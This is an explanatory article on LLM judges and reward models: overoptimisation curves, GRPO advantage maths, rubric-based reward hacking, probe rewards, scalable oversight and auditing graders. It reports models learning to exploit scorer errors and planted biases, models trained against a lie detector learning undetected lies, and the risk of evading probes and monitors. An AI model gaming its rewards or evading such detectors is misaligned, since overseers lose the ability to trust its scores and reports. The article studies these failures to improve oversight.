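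Human inconsistency doesn't explain all of a judge's errors, however. Having more people rate each text reduces the effect of random differences between raters, but it doesn't correct a judge's tendency to rate a point too high. And if a judge's ratings contradict its own comparisons, the judge is inconsistent regardless of what people think of the responses.

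## What happens when a model is trained to raise these scores?

A scoring error does limited damage when the score only describes a model's output, but it does more when developers train the model to raise its scores, because the model then learns from the scorer's mistakes as well as its correct judgments.

Suppose a judge is accurate except on one kind of response, which deserves a 2 but gets a 10. If one response in 1,000 is of this kind, the mistake raises the average rating by only 0.008 points. Then suppose a developer uses best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If no other response gets more than a 9, the program keeps an overrated response whenever there is one. That happens on 1.6% of prompts when n is 16, 23% when n is 256, and 98% when n is 4,096.

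Reinforcement learning can go further, because each round of training makes high-scoring responses more common in the next. An error that affected one response in 1,000 at the start may affect most of them by the end. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) observes that an optimiser favours outputs where the judge's score doesn't match how well the output does the task, because the score is easiest to raise there.

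A reward model can make such errors even if it scores ordinary responses well. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which the learned reward is exactly right for responses whose activations vary only along a few familiar directions. The learned reward direction is w = w* + e, where w* gives the true reward and e is an error perpendicular to the familiar directions. For an ordinary response with activation h, e · h is zero and the score is correct. Optimisation can find responses whose activations extend far along e, which raises their scores by e · h without improving their quality.

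### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of optimising against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled the pairs used to train other reward models, called proxies. The researchers then optimised against a proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward. The gold reward rose at first, peaked and then fell, although the outputs were still being optimised for a higher proxy reward. The paper calls this overoptimisation.

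For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is 7.4. In this formula, the value of d at which the gain returns to zero is always about 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever the constants.

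The rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the original study found no clear law for how the amount of preference data changes the curve.

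### Recent measurements with LLM judges

The same curve appears when the reward comes from an LLM judge with a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers on a separate medical benchmark. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell by about 3 points, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak.

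A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. But Claude's errors might have changed as the model's writing changed, and no people graded these answers.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how a judge's errors accumulate. At each checkpoint, the paper measures what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Before training, GPT-4o mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. That 10% is a share of all criteria rather than newly credited ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they illustrate how a modest error rate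 can account for most of a model's gains late in training.

With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. But the stronger judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% of prompts without it. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

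The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics, and they trained only one model per setting.

A controlled test in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) had a much more extreme result. Training a model on just 320 responses with a flawed checker raised the share of responses that the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of the responses accepted before training were wrong, so the model was rewarded for many errors from the start.

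### How GRPO turns scores into training signals

All three of these 2026 studies used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. Each response gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely. *FairJudge* (2026) writes it as

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is the response's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. If a judge rates all eight responses in a group at 8, every score equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

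If the judge gives one of them a 9, the mean becomes 8.125 and the standard deviation 0.331. The advantage is 0.875 / 0.331 = +2.65 for the 9 and −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38 for each 8. Training then makes the response with the 9 more likely and the others less likely, whether the extra point reflects quality or noise. The last column of the table shows the advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares this variant with the original.

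| Scores of eight responses | Lowest and highest advantage | Without dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Seven 8s and a 9 | −0.38 and +2.65 | −0.125 and +0.875 |
| Seven 8s and a 10 | −0.38 and +2.65 | −0.25 and +1.75 |
| 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 | −1.53 and +1.53 | −3.5 and +3.5 |
| 8.00, 8.01, 8.02 and so on up to 8.07 | −1.53 and +1.53 | −0.035 and +0.035 |

GRPO therefore discards the overall size of the score gaps in a group and keeps only their proportions. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, so only the sign of the difference remains. A slight preference on one prompt can then have as much influence as an overwhelming one on another, even if the reward model's gaps measure preference strength well.

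Subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation helps with reward models, whose zero point and unit are arbitrary. The subtraction removes any constant the model adds for a particular prompt, and the division removes the unit. Skywork's wide score gaps and ArmoRM's tiny ones can then produce the same training signal.

However, the division magnifies noise when the responses are about equally good. Suppose a judge gives each of eight equally good responses a 9 with probability 0.1 and an 8 otherwise. About 57% of such groups will contain both ratings, and each of those groups will change the model even though no response was better than the others. Random errors like these tend to cancel out over many prompts, but biases accumulate. If the judge gives the stray 9s more often to longer responses, for example, the model will learn to write longer responses.

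Whether to keep the division depends on how noisy the scores are compared with the real differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

Score compression makes this choice harder for LLM judges. If a judge gives nearly every response the same rating, its score adds almost nothing to the comparison within a group, according to *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026). Expected scores would break many of these ties, but after the division, differences of a hundredth of a point count as much as differences of a whole point, as the last row of the table shows. These small differences would help only if they usually favored the better response.

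*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a recommendation model, where the reward was the fraction of up to 40 people who had named an item. If only one response in a group contained a named item, it got the same advantage whether one person or all 40 had named it. One training run with these fractional rewards broke down after about 850 steps. Another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, so magnifying small reward differences isn't always harmful. Dividing by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch of prompts is a possible compromise, because small differences within a group then stay small.

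### Do trained models pick up a scorer's biases?

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that added known biases to a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a particular feature. The four features were certain words, a tone of blessing, self-praise and a specific format. They tested each feature on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions.

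The model adopted the rewarded feature in six of the eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. Features that correlated with good answers early in training tended to spread sooner, which makes sense because training was already reinforcing those answers. Six runs are limited evidence for this pattern.

The model also lost some of its ability when it adopted a bias. On a test of instruction following, it scored 33.3% after training without a bonus and 23.7% after training with the bonus for self-praise. On health questions, it scored 47.4% without the bonus and 36.1% with it, which is below the 42.8% it scored before any training. However, a bonus of 0.5 is large, so the weaker biases of an ordinary judge may take longer to show up or have less effect.

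Evidence on biases that nobody planted is less direct:

- **Apologies.** *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour responses containing apologies. The model in training produced more and more of them until training collapsed.
- **Length.** In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, responses became much longer during training and contained more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics rewarded extra content, so this growth doesn't show that the judge itself had a length bias.
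- **Style.** Yang and colleagues found that their model's responses became less varied and more like templates late in training.
- **Confidence.** The penalty on hedging that Fein and colleagues measured could teach a model to sound too sure of itself, but they did not train any models with these rewards to find out.

### How well do the remedies work?

A bounded reward limits how much a model can gain from an extreme score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare each response with one or more reference responses to the same prompt and replace its reward r with

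σ(r − r_ref)

averaged over the references. Here σ is the logistic function again, so the new reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the response beats the reference. A lead of 3 earns 0.95 and a lead of 10 earns 0.99995, which leaves little reason to push the score any higher.

The effect of bounding the reward depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. ArmoRM's score gaps are so small that they fall on the nearly straight part of the logistic curve, so the transformation barely compresses them. GRPO can also undo the compression when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven responses score 3 above the reference and one scores 10 above it, their bounded rewards differ by less than 0.05, but after the division the highest one still has an advantage of +2.65. A bounded reward therefore seems better suited to training without that division. Fein and colleagues note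 that bounding also can't remove a specific bias. By contrast, projecting out a length direction improved best-of-64 selection on open-ended prompts for four of their five reward models.

Ensembles average several scorers in the hope that their errors differ. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) cites an earlier finding that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Averaging does not remove errors that the scorers share, and the same is true when LLM judges are combined.

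The method that Yang and colleagues propose works like an ensemble but needs no extra scorers. At each training step, it ignores a random part of the rubric, so the model can't rely on the same criterion being rewarded every time. All the responses in a group face the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. These are Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Criteria ignored | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
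|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring half the criteria raised the science score late in training by 7 points. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have raised it by 17, so ignoring criteria slows overoptimisation but doesn't prevent it. However, finding the peak requires a better judge than the one used for training. The researchers used Claude only for occasional checks because it costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

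Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, collected its responses, and measured how much less likely the same model was to write those responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of their peak. However, it can't reveal a bad rubric, because a model can fully learn to follow one.

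Another approach is to have a stronger judge check a sample of the responses and heavily penalise those that the training judge overrated. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) shows that GRPO limits the effect of such penalties because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one of eight responses is penalised, its advantage can't fall below −2.47 (using the sample standard deviation), however large the penalty. When the penalty is very large, the other seven each get an advantage close to +0.35, including any overrated responses that the stronger judge didn't check. The article proposes checking whole groups and correcting the advantages after the division, rather than the scores before it.

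### Can a reward read from activations survive training?

Probes are an attractive source of rewards because they can sometimes extract a better judgment from a model's activations than the model gives in words. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims. One set of probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and a second set of probes scored how well it did. The probes had learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. The researchers estimate that computing rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes and would have cost $344,000 with Gemini.

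Before any training, Gemma wrote 256 attempts at dealing with each false claim. Choosing the best attempt with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing it with Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. As in other comparisons of this kind, the probes had the benefit of labels that Gemma's ratings lacked.

The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Most of that reduction came from inserting or applying corrections while the model wrote. The trained model alone made 10% fewer false claims. It made about as many claims as before, so it had not improved just by saying less.

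Training a model to raise a probe's score can make the probe unreliable in two ways. The model may learn to produce text that the probe scores incorrectly. Reward models ordinarily have the same problem, since a linear reward head is itself a probe on the final activations. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the model may also start to represent the same content differently, so that the probe no longer detects it. To guard against this second problem, Prasad and colleagues ran the text through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probes to the copy's activations.

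After 360 steps, the reward probes were still useful. They selected good corrections about equally well from the trained model's activations and from the frozen copy's, although this comparison covers only one training run. Gemini supplied both the probes' labels and the final grades, so an error that Gemini and the probes shared would have gone unnoticed. The researchers say the model might learn to evade the probes with further optimisation. Training for much longer, with people checking the facts, would be a harder test.

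In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a lie detector on a model's activations and used it to help label preference data. The simulated raters preferred lies that went undetected. Some of the resulting models were mostly honest, while others mostly told lies that the detector missed. Honesty was more likely when the detector was more accurate, when a penalty kept the model closer to its original behaviour, and when the training method allowed less exploration. The detector read the original model's activations, so freezing the scorer did not by itself prevent evasion.

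A probe held out of training can help reveal such evasion. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) tries this and two other safeguards: training against several probes at once and fitting new probes afterwards. If scores improve on the probe used as the reward but not on a held-out probe, the model has probably learned to satisfy that particular reward probe. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because probes trained on the same labels can make the same errors.

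## How far can AI graders be relied on to oversee other AI systems?

Researchers usually detect overoptimisation by using a better judge than the one they trained against. For the most capable AI systems, there may be no better judge, and people may be unable to check the systems' work because there is too much of it or it is too difficult. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise such work anyway, in this case by using models to grade other models.

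The volume of code to review is already a problem in software development. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that some people see human review as a bottleneck, and that an automated Claude reviewer now checks all proposed code changes at Anthropic, Claude's developer. When Claude also wrote the change, the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the author.

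### Rankings, alarms and trends

How accurate a grader's scores need to be depends on how they are used. Suppose a judge rates the safety of an AI agent's actions from 1 to 10, and every rating is one point too high. A developer can still use the ratings to pick the safest of several plans, because the order stays the same. But if a rating below 5 triggers an alarm, an action that deserves a 4 gets a 5 and doesn't trigger it. If the developer tracks the monthly average, it will be one point too high, but it will still show correctly how much the ratings rise or fall from month to month.

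Other errors do their damage elsewhere:

| Error | Picking the best candidate | Raising an alarm | Measuring a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating one point too high | No effect | Bad actions pass | Level wrong, change right |
| Random errors | Close candidates swap places | Misses and false alarms | Mostly averages out |
| Good and bad work both rated near 10 | Many ties | No useful cut-off | Hides improvement |
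| One model family overrated | Its candidates win too often | Its failures pass | Wrong if the family's share of the work changes |
| Judge becomes more lenient over time | No effect within one batch | More bad actions pass each month | False improvement |

Using a judge as an alarm is especially hard when failures are rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 1,089, of which only 90 are harmful. Yet the same judge is excellent at ranking actions, since it would rank a random harmful action as worse than a random harmless one 94.5% of the time (counting ties as half).

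Some benchmarks combine a ranking with a threshold. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes 91 agent tasks scored by pairwise comparison to produce a ranking. It also includes 100 questions about long PDFs, graded by an LLM, where an answer passes only if it meets every criterion in its rubric. A slightly strict judge matters much more on the PDF questions. If it wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer with ten criteria fails 18% of the time.

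### Grading work that the judge can't do

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 70 research-level problems written by mathematics faculty. More than half were too hard for every model the researchers tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Stronger models have appeared since, but the four open models used as judges were weaker than those two. Each problem had one solution by an expert and nine by language models, four correct and five wrong. The judges graded every solution from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged 64 grades per solution.

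The two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, while the two Qwen3 judges, especially the larger one, gave mostly grades near 10. This hurt the ranking surprisingly little, probably because averaging 64 grades preserves differences that a single grade would lose. Qwen3-235B ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 69.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. A judge that gives nearly everything a 10 would be much less useful for flagging wrong solutions. Each Qwen3 judge also scored 53% of the wrong solutions above its own average for the same problem.

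Changing the prompt hardly changed how the judges ranked the solutions. The researchers repeated the grading with a 0–7 scale and with a question about whether the solution was correct. For the two GPT-OSS judges, the rank correlations between prompts were all above 0.9, although the scores shifted. A developer could therefore change the prompt and keep nearly the same ranking, but a cut-off chosen for one prompt might not work for another. A stable ranking is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge can make the same error under every prompt. These same judges put the wrong solution first about three times in ten.

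Specialised reward models did worse. AceMath-72B put the correct solution first in only 20.8% of comparisons. Son and colleagues attribute the reward models' weak results to using much less computation, since each scored a solution only once. Less computation can't explain a result so far below 50%, because noise alone would move it towards 50%. Reversing AceMath's ranking would give 79.2%, close to the best result in the study. Its score evidently rose with some feature that was more common in this set's wrong answers, possibly a style of writing.

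#### Judging a solution by its consequences

The researchers' alternative, consequence-based utility, doesn't ask a model for a grade. It works as follows:

1. Take a related problem whose answer is known. The faculty authors wrote up to two for each original problem.
2. Show a model the original problem with one candidate solution, and ask it to solve the related problem.
3. Repeat this many times. The candidate's score is the share of correct answers to the related problems.

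One of the original problems, for example, reduces to counting certain objects attached to a symmetry group, and the answer is 11,504. A wrong solution counted a different kind of object and got 170. A model that copies this mistake will probably fail on the related problem, which asks for the same count for another group.

The table compares each model's results, in percent, as a judge and when used in this way. The last two columns show how often the expert's solution scored above the average wrong one.

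| Model | Correct above wrong, judge | Correct above wrong, consequences | Expert above wrong, judge | Expert above wrong, consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.0 | 79.2 | 52.9 | 74.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.4 | 79.6 | 48.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.8 | 76.2 | 47.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 81.4 |

The most worrying result is that two of the four judges scored a correct solution by a mathematician above the average wrong one less than half the time. The mathematicians often wrote tersely, and the researchers think the judges gave too much credit to length and conventional formatting. If so, the judges were partly grading how much a solution looked like a language model's work.

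The consequence-based score is also more conservative than the judge's. With Qwen3-235B, 52% of the correct machine-written solutions received an above-average consequence-based score, compared with 90% under the judge. But across the four models, only 8% to 14% of wrong solutions scored above average on the consequence-based measure. A high score is therefore good evidence that a solution is right, but a low score is weak evidence that it is wrong.

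The method needs related problems of suitable difficulty, because the model will solve very easy problems and fail very hard ones whichever candidate solution it is shown. On contest-level mathematics, the ordinary judge chose a correct solution 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the consequence-based score. The consequence-based score did better on two sets of graduate-level problems with automatically generated related problems, though there the correct answers came from agreement among models. The study also selected among fixed solutions, whereas a model trained to raise this score might learn to write general hints that help with related problems without solving the original one.

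### Do more judges help?

Because the judges in a panel share some of their errors, the average of n judges is only as reliable as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, assuming that all the errors are of similar size. The six small judges that Liu, James and colleagues combined had an average error correlation of 0.78. At that level, a panel of 26 is worth 1.27 independent judges, and a panel of 1,000 is worth 1.28.

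*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a shared opinion. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 exam answers out of 10. Each grader had the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's essay.

On ten answers, the examiners agreed with one another as well as three leading models did. The examiners' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the other five answers, all to one question, their alpha was −0.34. They disagreed mainly about three essays that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, a case the regulation doesn't cover. Two examiners considered the essays good and gave them 6 to 8, while the third considered the reasoning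 unusable and gave them 1 or 2.

Nearly all the models took the lenient side. On the three disputed essays, 22 of the 26 averaged between 5 and 8, and three averaged between 3 and 5. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner with an average of 2.33, but it did not stay within that examiner's range. Larger models were no more likely to take the strict view.

How surprising it is that none of the 26 models held the strict view depends on how common that view is among examiners. If the models were like examiners picked independently at random, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 38,000 if a third of examiners held the view, and about 6% if a tenth did. Three examiners are too few to show how common the view is. The study also doesn't establish that the lenient reading is wrong.

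Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a judge for its agreement with a human panel favours the majority reading. That is a good reason to be careful with benchmarks based on such agreement, but it doesn't explain this result, because the researchers did not choose the 26 models that way. Similar training data could explain the result, but the experiment doesn't test this.

People overseeing AI systems can mistake agreement among AI graders for certainty. The three leading models had an alpha of 0.77 over all 15 answers, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. A system that sent an answer to a person only when its AI judges disagreed would probably miss some of the cases on which experts disagree most. Adding a rule about missing citations to the rubric would help more here than adding judges.

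### Judges that grade their relatives

Shared errors matter more when the judge is related to the model it grades. Akarajaradwong and colleagues review earlier work documenting self-preference, in which a judge overrates its own writing. All five reward models in Fein and colleagues' study favoured text typical of one Qwen model, so scorers built on other models can also favour a particular model's style.

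A judge may give its own model family's work a high score because it favours that family or because the work is better. Having judges from two families score the same work from both helps to separate these explanations. Suppose judge A gives family A's work 8.2 and family B's 7.6, while judge B gives the same work 7.8 and 7.9. Judge A scores family A 0.6 points higher than family B, and judge B scores it 0.1 points lower. The difference of 0.7 points is the two judges' combined bias towards their own families, because differences in overall strictness and the true gap in quality cancel out. The calculation doesn't show which judge is responsible, and it misses any bias that both share.

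### Claude's ratings of Anthropic's research

Anthropic now uses ratings by its own models to measure how much of its research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the share of AI research and development that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

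The low February figure is useful for judging the August one. If p is the true share of work that Claude led, the rater will report

reported share = t · p + f · (1 − p)

where t is the proportion of Claude-led work that it labels correctly, and f is the proportion of other work that it wrongly credits to Claude. A reported share below 1% in February means that f was then at most about 1%. If the same error rate held in August, false credit would account for only about one of the 26 percentage points. A rater that had always been too generous to Claude could not have produced this rise.

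The total could have changed between the two months because the rater's errors changed, for example if the rating model or its instructions were different. Even with the same rater, the work itself might have changed. If a person now chooses the question and Claude runs the experiments in more projects, more of them are borderline cases of "led", and a small difference in how the rater interprets that word can change the total a lot. Several Claude models might all settle on one interpretation, as the judges of the Thai essays did, so their agreement would not show that the interpretation is right.

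People could check this by labelling a random sample of work from both months without seeing Claude's ratings. With 400 pieces of work from August, they could estimate the share to within about 4 percentage points, not counting their own labelling mistakes. They could also rate February's work again with August's rater to see whether the rater had changed, and use a rater from another company to help detect favouritism.

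Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor measurements like these. An early case shows how hard outside checking can be. METR, an independent evaluator, had extensive access to private data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

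In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even a steep trend can't show whether they did, because that depends on the level reached.

### Auditing graders through their activations

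A grader's activations may show that a judgment is unreliable when its printed score doesn't. Probes on small judges could partly predict which verdicts would flip when two responses swapped places, and which scores a surface cue had unfairly lowered. People could check those cases first. Auditors could also test whether an activation direction for length or for one model's style changes the scores, and repeat the test whenever the grader changes.

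Random checks should continue alongside flagging, because a probe can miss the same errors as the judge. If people have time to check 100 verdicts out of 1,000, they could check 80 flagged verdicts and a random sample of 20 from the rest. If 15% of the unflagged verdicts were wrong, those 20 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. They would also give a rough estimate of how much the probe was missing, which checking only flagged verdicts cannot provide.

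The most obvious obstacle to auditing a judge's activations is access, since many of the strongest judges are closed. Their developers can read the activations and could let independent evaluators do the same, but Artificial Analysis or a university with only an ordinary subscription could not run this audit.

Labels are harder to avoid, because most probes learn from human judgments and scalable oversight concerns work that people struggle to judge. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions, or around $42,000 for the 70 problems. Researchers could instead train a probe on work that people can check and apply it to harder work, but probes trained on labels often lost accuracy on new benchmarks. Label-free probes transferred better, though that result comes from ordinary text and common-sense questions. A useful test would be to train both kinds on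 contest mathematics and try them on the research-level problems, including the terse expert solutions that the judges underrated.

It is also uncertain whether these methods work on frontier graders, because the evidence comes mainly from smaller open models, often ones that gave a score without reasoning first.

Finally, an auditor built from a related model may not notice a trait that the two models share. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment with small models, some of which had an unusual interest in Italian food and others in submarines. The auditors were "oracles", models that describe another model's activations in words. One was built on an Italian-food model, one on a submarine model and one on a model with neither quirk. These are their approximate detection accuracies when they read differences in activations:

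| Auditor built on | Italian-food models | Submarine models |
|---|---|---|
| Italian-food model | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| Submarine model | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Model with neither quirk | 0.65 | 0.7 |

Each auditor found the other quirk but mostly missed its own. The quirks were artificial and an LLM judge scored the results, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a frontier grader. If the pattern does carry over, a company that audits its grader with a closely related model could miss the biases the two models share. Auditing with the model from before the quirk appeared worked well here, but the researchers knew which model that was. If a bias came from pretraining, every later version of the model might share it.
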